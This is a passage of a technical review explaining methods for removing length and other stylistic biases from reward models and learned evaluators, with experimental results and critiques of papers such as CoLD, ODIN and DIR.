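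However, a component needs relevant knowledge as well as the question to judge which answer is better. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. The decoder reconstructed this representation better from the original response than from a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases. But it did equally well on preferred and rejected responses, which are usually both on topic, so using it to predict preferences gave about 50% accuracy.

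### A cue can exist without the evaluator using it

Even when a partial-input model has found a real nuisance, the main evaluator may not rely on it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this in October on AI judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and say which step caused the failure. To do this properly, the judges must compare steps. For instance, the agent may say a book is ready to be placed even though an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

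On one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier that scored each step by its words, without access to the other steps, found the faulty step every time. Given the whole log, GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. An even simpler rule, picking the last step with written reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time, because the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors in a way that left no reasoning after the faulty step.

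To see which judges used this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Small Qwen models fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels, which had scored nearly 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points.

A partial-input model's success shows that the data contains a cue, but a second experiment is needed to show that an evaluator depends on it. The risk of such dependence is greatest for evaluators trained on the same data, as reward models usually are.

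### Prompt-free reward

A reward model can also serve as its own partial-input model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that each pair of responses normally appears in training with only one prompt, so the model can lower its loss on the pair without using the prompt. When they replaced the prompts with random ones from the dataset, the reward gaps between paired responses stayed centred on their original values for QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model.

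They divide the gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the number d that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce these two responses. Subtracting d leaves the model with no average preference between the responses across prompts, so any remaining preference depends on the prompt. For example, if two prompts are equally likely and have gaps of 3 and 1, d is 2, and subtracting it leaves gaps of +1 and −1. Raising d always lowers the average, so a simple search finds the right value without a second model.

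During training, the method updates the reward model only on pairs where d adds little to the preferred response's lead or works against it. It returns the other pairs to the pool to be drawn again later. To test this, the researchers built a dataset in which the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs. A small Llama model trained on this dataset scored 50.6% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method.

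In another test, the training data also included copies of some pairs with the labels reversed and a prompt instruction that justified the reversal, such as "Give a response that is as short as possible." Ordinary training on this mixture gave 46.4%. The new method gave 51.6%, nearly the 52.0% that ordinary training reached without the added pairs.

Mao and colleagues name the additive split as their main limitation, and they don't trust the prompt-related part enough to use it as a score. Treating prompt-free reward as prejudice is also a problem. Every prompt likely to produce the two autumn answers is about leaf colour, so the gap between their rewards barely changes from prompt to prompt. The formula would assign almost all of that gap to d, including whatever the model has learned about the false hormone. If only one prompt is plausible, d is the whole gap. A false statement is a fault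 under any prompt, so this method can't distinguish it from excessive length.

### Unrelated prompts instead of missing ones

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid the blinded component altogether. They keep every input complete and add training pairs that mix in responses to unrelated prompts, with two rules for the labels:

- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, even if annotators had originally rejected it.
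- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

Under the first rule, a long, well-formatted response loses if it answers the wrong question. Under the second, formatting gives a response no advantage when neither response is relevant. Neither rule requires anyone to specify which stylistic features the model should ignore. The rules can produce 14 extra examples for each original pair, but most are too easy to be useful. The researchers sampled half and kept those that an ordinary reward model misjudged by at least 20 percentage points, which increased the dataset from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

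The new reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary one. Accuracy improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward model was used to choose the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses, and the new reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to choose responses that began with it.

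These are large gains, but the model learns mostly about relevance from the added pairs, and little about correctness. The answer about the autumn hormone is on topic, so it is preferred in every added pair that sets it against an unrelated response. The ties also train the model to score a true statement no higher than a false one when both are off topic. That might have contributed to the loss in reasoning, although Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and coding are less affected by style. The original pairs also remain in the training data, and the preferred response is the longer one in about 60% of them.

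Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches on RewardBench using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 72% with ordinary training, 77% with the pairs that included unrelated responses, and 82% with their own method.

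## Noise, small models and length-trained heads in reward models

Masking hides words from the blinded component, and shuffling hides their order. Reward-model researchers have mostly kept the whole response in the input and tried to limit how much of it the component uses. They add random noise to its input, choose a model too small to learn much beyond crude patterns, or train it directly to track length.

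### Small models as blinded components

The use of a small model as a blind goes back to *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020). Earlier methods required someone to know the bias in advance and build a component around it. Sanh and colleagues instead gave the component the full input and relied on its limited capacity. They trained TinyBERT, with about 4 million parameters, normally and then froze it. They then trained the main model, BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, on the same data in a product of experts with TinyBERT.

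On MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset, TinyBERT scored 67% and an ordinary BERT 84%. The researchers examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, and the two shared at least five words. These are the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset, and TinyBERT learned them without anyone specifying them in advance. On the HANS examples where shared words mislead, BERT's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while its MNLI accuracy fell by about three points.

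But the component must be weak enough, and it's hard to know in advance how weak. With a 41-million-parameter weak learner, the main model scored 97% on the misleading HANS examples, 3% on the HANS examples where shared words point the right way, and 28% on MNLI, where random guessing would give about 33%. On HANS it answered "does not follow" nearly every time. The larger weak learner already predicted most training labels well, presumably in part by using content, so the main model had little left to learn from except the weak learner's mistakes.

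Even TinyBERT may have picked up some content. On a reading-comprehension test, the product of experts lowered the main model's score from 88.7 to 83.1. Adding some of the ordinary loss raised it to 86.5 and also improved the score on a version with planted distractors from 54.9 to 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak learner had learned useful information on this task, so removing everything it predicted was a mistake.

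### A noisy expert beside a large one

Shen and colleagues applied this idea to reward models. They train a bias-only expert, the 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ, together with the 7-billion-parameter main expert. They also add Gaussian noise to the small expert's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of a response. The noise doesn't change the number of tokens, so the small expert still has information about the response's length. They train the small expert at a higher learning rate than the main expert, on the theory that small models trained quickly learn simpler patterns.

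According to the paper's text, the small expert's learning rate is typically three times as high, but the listed settings are 8 and 5 millionths, a ratio of 1.6. The published formula takes the logarithm of each score, but some of the reported scores are negative, so it can't be meant literally. Presumably the code adds the scores, as a standard product of experts does.

The listed settings also omit the scale of the noise, which matters more. If the noise is small compared with the distances between embeddings, the model can still identify nearly every word. Random noise also tends to average out over features spread across the whole input, as it did with the noisy bird photographs. In a response, those features include length, but also the topic and whether the answer is a refusal.

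Training both experts together creates another problem, because the loss depends only on the sum of their score gaps. If the gaps add up to two points, the loss is the same whether the main expert contributes both points, the small expert contributes both, or each contributes one. So nothing in the loss assigns length to the small expert, and whether it learns length depends entirely on the noise, the size difference and the learning rates. Sanh and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the weak learner before they started training the main model.

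### Shorter answers, but most of the correlation remains

Shen and colleagues trained policies from three starting models, using Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The lengths below are probably in characters, since the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens. The correlations are between reward and length on HH's evaluation data.

| Starting model | Length before training | After training, ordinary reward | After training, corrected reward | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, corrected |
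|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

For Alpaca, the correction prevented 103 of the 176 characters of growth in answer length. However, the correlation between reward and length fell by only 16% to 24%. That correlation was also a poor predictor of how much answers grew in training. Alpaca's ordinary reward model had the weakest correlation with length, yet its policy's answers grew the most.

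Human raters preferred the Alpaca policy trained on the corrected reward to the one trained on the ordinary reward 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 preferred it 59.6% of the time. Language-model judges of that period tended to favour longer answers, so GPT-4's preference for the corrected policy's shorter answers is encouraging. But the human win rate against the starting model was only 54.2%, and the researchers describe their human evaluation sample as limited.

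They also don't report how much of the gains came from changes in length. Singhal and colleagues measured this for ordinary reward models by comparing answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward remained in that comparison, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. A similar comparison here would have helped to show whether the policy learned anything from the corrected reward besides writing shorter answers.

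### How much content gets through the noise

The results most damaging to the method are in an appendix table, where Shen and colleagues report how often each BLOOMZ expert agreed with the annotators.

| Model size | Bias-only expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* gives the closest figure for length alone. In its test set, drawn from HH, the longer response is preferred in 58% of pairs, though these may not be the same pairs that Shen and colleagues used. The 560-million-parameter expert does no better than that, so it could be relying on length alone. The 7.1-billion-parameter expert scores almost nine points above the 58% figure and nearly matches an ordinary BLOOMZ reward model, which scored 66.9%, so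 the noise barely reduced its accuracy.

The nine extra points could come from content. They could also come from nuisances that nobody named, such as an apologetic tone or stock phrases, which would be harmless. A length rule more elaborate than "the longer one wins" might also add a little.

The main expert's score makes it hard to believe that the noisy expert reached 66.7% on nuisances alone and that the correction worked. If both were true, the main expert must have reached 67.5% on largely separate evidence. The two scores are also within a point of each other at every size. More likely, the experts learned much the same things. The paper doesn't report how often they agree on individual pairs, which would help settle the question.

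This counts less clearly against the configuration the researchers recommend, which pairs a 560-million-parameter expert with a 7-billion-parameter one. The table apparently pairs experts of equal size, because a 7-billion-parameter main expert would be unlikely to fall to 57.1%. If so, the small noisy expert might capture mostly bias. But the ablation table, which is supposed to isolate the effect of each part, lists bias-only accuracies of 66.6% and 66.7% for BLOOMZ, and the settings name the 560-million-parameter model as the bias-only expert, so the two tables can't be describing the same model.

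The ablation table has other problems. Its rows are the ordinary model at 66.94%, "w/o PoE" at 67.11% and "w/o Input Noise" at 67.53%. The "w/o PoE" row lists a bias-only expert, which a model without a product of experts shouldn't have. No row shows the full method, and the best result is in the row labeled as lacking noise. The labels would make sense if "w/o" should be "with". In that case, adding noise lowered the bias-only expert's accuracy by only 0.15 points.

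The researchers also trained an Alpaca policy against the bias-only expert alone. Its answers averaged 684 characters, about as long as with the ordinary reward model. A separate reward model, built on GPT-J, scored them at 0.148, below both the starting model (0.191) and the policy trained on the corrected reward (0.221). This suggests that the bias-only expert rewards mostly superficial features. But the corrected LLaMA reward model gave the same answers an average of 2.930, higher than for any other policy, including the one trained on the corrected reward (2.850). The gap was wider on a second set of prompts (3.845 to 3.428). If the corrected reward model had stopped relying on the features the bias-only expert rewards, it should not have given its highest scores to answers optimised for those features.

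### CoLD: scrambled tokens and a correlation loss

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, applied the idea to process reward models for maths, which score each step between 0 and 1. To show the length bias, they lengthened correct and incorrect steps by repeating them or having a language model reword them. The longer versions got higher scores. In a manual check of 300 reworded steps, 95.3% had kept their meaning.

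Their remedy combines a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, a half-billion-parameter bias estimator that receives corrupted text, and joint training that pushes the estimator toward relying on length and the 7-billion-parameter main evaluator away from it.

The main text describes the corruption as Gaussian noise, following Shen and colleagues, but the appendix shows something much harsher. It adds the noise to token IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the model's vocabulary:

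new ID = old ID + 5ε, rounded down

where ε is a random number from a bell curve cut off at −1 and 1. A token stays the same only if ε falls between 0 and 0.2, which happens about 12% of the time. Otherwise it turns into a token up to five places away in the vocabulary, which is usually unrelated. The result is mostly gibberish with the right number of tokens. Tripling the noise reduces the share of unchanged tokens only to about 4%, which may be why stronger noise made little difference in their tests.

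Removing the noise lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus, another set of maths problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic leakage. The drop fits their explanation, although they did not measure how well the estimator could predict correctness with and without noise. They also concede that some leakage may remain.

During training, the loss is

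loss = cross-entropy of r·σ(b) + 0.1·ρ_r² − 0.5·ρ_b²

where r is the main evaluator's score, b is the estimator's output, and ρ_r and ρ_b are their correlations with step length. The cross-entropy term fits the product to labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. The middle term makes the main evaluator's score less dependent on length, and the last one rewards the estimator for tracking length.

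Because ρ_b is squared, a correlation of −0.9 has the same effect on the last term as one of +0.9, so the estimator can satisfy that term by giving longer steps lower outputs. Only the cross-entropy term favours one direction, since it raises σ(b) for steps labelled correct. The direction would then depend on whether longer steps are labelled correct more often in the training data.

### What the scoring formula does

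The direction matters because b enters the final score:

score = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − α·length

= (r − c)·σ(b) − α·length

Engineers choose the constants c and α. The second line shows that the estimator stretches or shrinks the distance between r and c, although the first line looks like a subtraction of bias. The table leaves out the length penalty and shows what happens when σ(b) doubles.

| Main evaluator's score r | c | σ(b) = 0.4 | σ(b) = 0.8 |
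|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

At c = 1.1, which Zheng and colleagues recommend as a general setting, r is always below c, so a larger b lowers every score. That is the intended effect if b rises with length. But it lowers the doubtful step's score three times as much as the good step's, so it doesn't correct only for length. At c = 0.7, which worked best for one of the three models that wrote the solutions, a larger b raises the score of any step with r above 0.7. If b rises with length, a long step that the main evaluator rates above 0.7 would then score even higher because of its length. The damage is limited because a solution's score is that of its worst step, so steps above c decide the outcome only when every step is above c.

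If b falls with length instead, all of this reverses, and c = 1.1 favours longer steps.

The appendix doesn't resolve either objection. It derives the subtraction from a causal argument, which subtracts the prediction the step would have received for its length alone from the full prediction. This explains why something should be subtracted, but not why the estimator should also multiply the main evaluator's score. The tests of c measure only accuracy and length. In a case study, the estimator gave similar outputs to a correct and an incorrect step, and its attention patterns were nearly the same for two unrelated sentences of equal length. These few examples suggest that the estimator mostly ignores meaning, but they don't show whether its output rises or falls with length.

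### Choosing the best of sixteen solutions

In the main test, the process reward model picked one of 16 solutions to each problem. Eight were originals and eight were lengthened versions of them, so an evaluator that favours length will tend to pick the lengthened ones. The table covers solutions by Llama-3-70B. The "noisy small expert" is a rerun of Shen and colleagues' method.

| Correction | MATH500 | GSM-Plus | Average length |
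|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 71.0% | 440 |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | 71.5% | 398 |
| Noisy small expert | 45.8% | 72.5% | 369 |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 71.5% | 414 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 72.1% | 315 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 73.2% | 366 |
| All three parts | 49.2% | 73.8% | 258 |

The blinded estimator has almost no effect by itself. Joint training helps a lot, but it also directly penalizes the main evaluator's correlation with length, and Zheng and colleagues never tested that penalty without the estimator. The estimator might therefore contribute little to the improvement. The best evidence that it contributes something is the two-point drop when they stopped corrupting its input.

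The full method gained only 1.1 points on average with solutions from each of two smaller models. For both models, the noisy small expert did worse than no correction, although its inventors designed it for chat rather than for steps in a proof. Results were better with solutions from stronger models. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. The chosen solutions were about 30% shorter.

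When half the candidates are padded, choosing shorter ones is weak evidence that the corrected model still responds to meaning. ProcessBench, where the evaluator must find the first wrong step in a solution, provides better evidence. The corrected model averaged 60.9 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, compared with 56.5 for another 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same human labels. The comparison omits the same model without the correction, so it can't isolate the correction's effect.

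### Two heads that both see the full text

If length is the known problem, engineers can simply measure it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used neither noise nor a second model. Their reward model has two output heads on the same internal representation, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The ordinary preference loss applies to the sum of the two scores, and an extra term separates them:

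length loss = |ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

Its minimum is −1, reached when Q has no correlation with length and L has a perfect positive correlation with it. Because the second term is not squared, L must rise with length, whereas CoLD leaves the sign open. Another term pushes the two heads' weights toward being perpendicular. The researchers also normalise the weights, since a quality head with all its weights at zero would otherwise satisfy both terms. They discard L after training.

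*ODIN* tested this on a conversation dataset where the longer response wins 66% of the time. The correlation between Q and length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, only 0.9 points below that of an ordinary reward model. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training data by length, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%. At each of three answer lengths, eight college students preferred policies trained with *ODIN* to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

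However, the quality head still favours longer responses more than annotators do, despite the near-zero correlation. It was correct 82.4% of the time when annotators preferred the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. These figures imply that the ordinary model picks the longer response in about 78% of pairs and the quality head in about 73%, compared with 66% for annotators.

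One possible reason is that the correlation is computed over a batch of responses to different prompts, while the preference loss compares only responses to the same prompt. The model can lower its scores for every response to a prompt that calls for long answers without affecting the preference loss. This offsets the correlation, so the model can still prefer the longer of any two answers to the same prompt. Another possibility is that the longer responses in this dataset are better. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

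### A curve fitted to length

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* again uses a separate component, whose only input is the length of the response, so no other information can reach it. Training starts with an ordinary reward model that has a length bias. A small network then learns a curve that matches the reward model's scores as closely as possible from length alone. The two then alternate, training for eight steps each. The reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while reducing its correlation with the curve, and the network refits the curve to whatever length bias remains.

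This loss also does not fix the sign of a correlation, but this is harmless here because the curve never enters the final score and the reward model only has to be uncorrelated with it.

The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases dips slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep lowering the scores of long responses even where extra length no longer raises them.

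The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column can be calculated from the two before it and the share of pairs in which annotators chose the longer response, which was 58%.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | When the longer response won | When the shorter response won | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
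| Two heads | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

Only the fitted curve brings the model's rate of picking the longer response close to the annotators' rate. With Gemma 2 9B, the model's rate fell from 69% to 54%, slightly below the annotators' rate, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

The better reward models also led to better answers from the policy. When the Qwen reward models chose the best of eight responses, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 72.6% for the fitted-curve version, 71.4% for two heads and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model. When the reward models relabelled preference data for training a policy, the win rates were 62.2%, 58.9% and 58.6% respectively.

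A length head or a length curve targets only length, the nuisance its builders named. If a reward model gives higher scores to bold type or flattery, either design will capture that bias only to the extent that it correlates with length. A small noisy expert could in principle learn such biases without anyone listing them, but its builders can't easily tell what else it has learned.

A single curve also treats every prompt alike, whether the user asked for one sentence or a full report. Bu and co-workers (2025) tried to address this by scoring length and quality separately and combining the scores differently for each prompt. Zheng and colleagues reran that method on maths steps, and its average accuracy was lower than with no correction for all three models that wrote the solutions. However, this method too was designed for chat.

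## Adversarial training and gradient reversal

The length heads and curves described so far mostly use a correlation to check whether the quality score still depends on length. A correlation of zero rules out little more than a straight-line relationship. Adversarial training instead uses a classifier, called the adversary, which engineers train to predict the nuisance from the evaluator's internal representation. At the same time, they train the evaluator to make the adversary fail. The adversary can use any pattern that reveals length, including ones a correlation would miss. But researchers have repeatedly recovered the nuisance from the representation after the adversary had failed.

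### One step of the game

The setup has three parts. An encoder h turns the text x into a representation, which is a list of numbers. A head c uses the representation to predict the label y, and the adversary uses it to predict the nuisance z. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the two goals as

adversary: minimize L(adv(h(x)), z)

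encoder and head: minimize L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

where L is the usual prediction loss. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse.

Gradient reversal trains the encoder and the adversary together in a single backward pass. Engineers insert a layer between the two that leaves the encoder's output unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The adversary still receives its ordinary gradient and improves, while the encoder receives a reversed gradient that pushes it to make the adversary's task harder. The constant λ sets how strong that push is.

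For example, suppose a reward model represents a pair of responses by a single number, h = 0.5. The first response is longer, and the annotator chose it. The head uses h itself as the score gap. The adversary multiplies h by 2, so it gives "the first is longer" a probability of σ(1), or 0.731. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 1, one update goes like this:

1. The adversary's multiplier rises from 2 to 2.013, which makes its prediction slightly better.
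2. The adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.538 with respect to h. Ordinary training would therefore raise h and make length easier to predict. The reversal layer turns this into +0.538.
3. The preference loss adds −0.378, because a larger h fits the annotator's choice better.
4. The sum is +0.160, so h falls from 0.5 to 0.484.

The adversary's probability drops to 0.726 despite its better multiplier. With λ = 0.5 the preference loss would have won, and h would have risen. (In a real network the encoder's weights change, and h moves as a result.)

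### Two things to hide

Adversarial training can hide the nuisance from the main evaluator. The adversary then predicts length or flattery, which requires labels for those features. The method can also hide content from a component meant to learn only the nuisance. Nobody has labels for content, so the adversary predicts the preference label instead.

Researchers have tried both in reward models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* used the first, but it did not work on the missing combinations of prompts and objectives described earlier. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* used the second, which risks losing the nuisance along with the content.

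A test on learned text metrics was more encouraging. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus et al., 2022) studied metrics that score summaries and chatbot replies without a human-written reference answer. Simple measures such as length, word overlap and perplexity (how unexpected a language model finds the text) agreed with human judgments about as well as these metrics did. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) describes the result more strongly, stating that the metrics often correlate better with such measures than with human scores.

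Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric for faithfulness, meaning whether a summary is true to its source, against an adversary for word overlap. The metric became much less correlated with overlap and still ranked pairs of systems well overall. It also did better at comparing faithful systems that write summaries largely in their own words, a comparison where existing metrics had failed. These systems all have low overlap with the source, so overlap doesn't distinguish them. This is good evidence that the metric's scores improved, but it doesn't establish that training removed information about overlap from the representation.

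### What a failed adversary proves

The case for hiding a nuisance this way rests on a short argument:

1. After training, the adversary cannot predict length from the representation.
2. Therefore the representation contains no information about length.
3. Therefore the score cannot depend on length, because the head computes it from the representation alone.

The last step is sound, but the step from the first statement to the second holds only for the adversary used. Suppose the representation contains two numbers, each 1 or −1, which have the same sign when the first response is longer and opposite signs when it is shorter. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear adversary trained in the usual way will predict 50% for every pair of responses, while a classifier that multiplies the two numbers will be right every time.

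An adversary may also fail because it is out of date. It trains against an encoder that keeps changing, so the encoder can defeat the adversary's current weights without removing any information. Freezing the encoder and training a new classifier from scratch tests for this.

Elazar and Goldberg did this with tweets. They trained a small recurrent network as the encoder, to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The adversary predicted the tweeter's race (which Elazar and Goldberg inferred from dialect), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%, and the adversary's accuracy ended up at around 50% in every setting.

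| Main task and hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training | Main task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets. The adversary had scored 49.0% in the first row, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the attribute was gone. The new classifier did even better on tweets not used in the adversarial training, scoring 59.7%.

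Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%. The main task failed to train with ten adversaries, or with one adversary at λ = 5. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the protected information.

### Shortcuts that survive removal

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used an adversary that needs no nuisance labels. It is trained to predict the inference label from the representation of the second sentence alone, so it targets the same shortcuts as the hypothesis-only models described earlier.

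Adversarial training barely lowered accuracy on the main task, from 84.2% to 83.6%. But when the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the second sentence, it did almost as well as a model built for that purpose, which scores about 69%. A classifier trained on the output of an untrained encoder with random weights scored 63.3%, while always picking the most common label would score 34.3%. The word embeddings alone may carry much of the signal through any network that isn't trained to remove it.

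The equivalent for a reward model would be an adversary that predicts the annotator's choice without access to the prompt. This would be risky, because such an adversary could detect errors like the "autumn hormone" without the prompt, and the encoder would then learn to discard information about them.

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tried to fix the problem by using more adversaries. When the second sentence was represented by 2,048 numbers, new classifiers recovered the label from it 66% of the time with no adversary in training, 62% with one and 53% with twenty. The label was easier to remove from smaller representations. With 256 numbers, a single adversary reduced recovery from 65% to 44%. This trend is unfavorable for modern reward models, many of which are built on 8-billion-parameter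 Llama models that use 4,096 numbers.

They also varied the type of classifier. Linear classifiers compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, while nonlinear ones can use combinations of those numbers, such as the matching signs above.

| Adversaries during training | New classifier afterwards | 2,048 numbers, ten adversaries | 512 numbers, five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 56% | 44% |
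| Linear | Nonlinear | 66% | 66% |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 61% | 55% |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 62% | 60% |

After the model was trained against linear adversaries, a nonlinear classifier still reached 66%, as high as the earlier figures without an adversary. Nonlinear adversaries helped only slightly against nonlinear classifiers, and did worse than linear adversaries against linear classifiers. Stacey and colleagues suggest that more nonlinear adversaries may be needed, but leave the question open.

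They also point out that removal only has to defeat the kind of classifier the model itself uses. The head of a reward model is usually a single linear layer, which partly justifies using linear adversaries. A linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing about length only if, and whenever, longer and shorter responses have the same average representation. A linear head then gives both groups the same average score, but the scores could still be more spread out for long responses. The guarantee no longer holds if developers later fine-tune the encoder or replace the head with a nonlinear one.

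Incomplete removal can still be useful. Training with twenty adversaries raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points across 13 test sets, compared with 1.6 for one adversary and 1.2 for a product of experts. Two of the test sets accounted for nearly four fifths of the 2.5-point gain.

### DIR: an adversary in a reward model

The most developed version for reward models is DIR, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* in December 2025. It replaces the adversary's accuracy with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it covers nonlinear relationships that a correlation misses. The objective is

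maximize I(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ · I(prediction; b)

where b is the nuisance label. For length, b indicates whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

Nobody can compute either term exactly for a large network. For the first, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss provides a lower bound, so training on preferences as usual takes care of it. The second takes two steps. The reward model computes its prediction from its representation H, and computation can't add information about b, so I(prediction; b) is at most I(H; b). Li and colleagues then use a bound called CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

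I(H; b) ≤ average of log q(b | H) with the true labels − average of log q(b | H) with labels drawn from the whole batch

q is an estimator network trained to predict b from H, so it is effectively an adversary. If H contains no information about b, q can predict the true labels no better than random ones, and the difference is zero.

The bound depends on the estimator. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the best possible estimator is 80% confident for every pair and right 80% of the time. The true mutual information is then 0.19 (in natural-log units), and CLUB gives 0.42, a loose but valid upper bound. If the estimator has instead learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair, CLUB gives 0 even though H still contains 0.19 units of information about length, which is the same problem as with the failed adversary.

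The appendix sets out to prove the inequality for any estimator, but the proof covers only one that matches the true probabilities. For the rest it relies on earlier work, and Li and colleagues do say that the bound becomes more accurate as the estimator improves. They therefore alternate the updates. For each batch of preference pairs:

1. The reward model encodes both responses, and the estimator receives the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's.
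2. The estimator, a two-layer nonlinear classifier, takes one or more steps toward predicting b.
3. The reward model takes a step that lowers the preference loss and λ times the CLUB term.

The estimator's learning rate is 500 times the reward model's initial rate, which should help it keep up with changes in the reward model. The CLUB term in the printed training loss has the wrong sign, so minimizing the loss would make length easier to predict, but the code presumably uses the correct sign.

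DIR is closely related to gradient reversal, but it acts much more strongly on the pairs that reveal their length most clearly. With two equally common labels, the CLUB term for a pair is half the log-odds that the estimator gives the true label, so its gradient with respect to those log-odds is always 0.5. Under gradient reversal with λ = 1, the gradient is one minus the estimator's probability for the true label. The two gradients match when that probability is 50%, but at 99% the one from gradient reversal is only 0.01.

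Both methods need a label for the nuisance, so DIR can't find a bias that nobody has named.

### What DIR changed

Li and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B and measured the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench. The correlation fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared, including a rerun of Shen and colleagues' noisy expert. The drop is modest for a method meant to remove the influence of length altogether.

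One possible reason is that the estimator missed some of the information. Another, as with *ODIN*, is that the two measures don't match, because b compares responses to the same prompt while the correlation also reflects differences between prompts. Training a fresh classifier on the frozen representation would help decide between these explanations, but the main results don't include that test.

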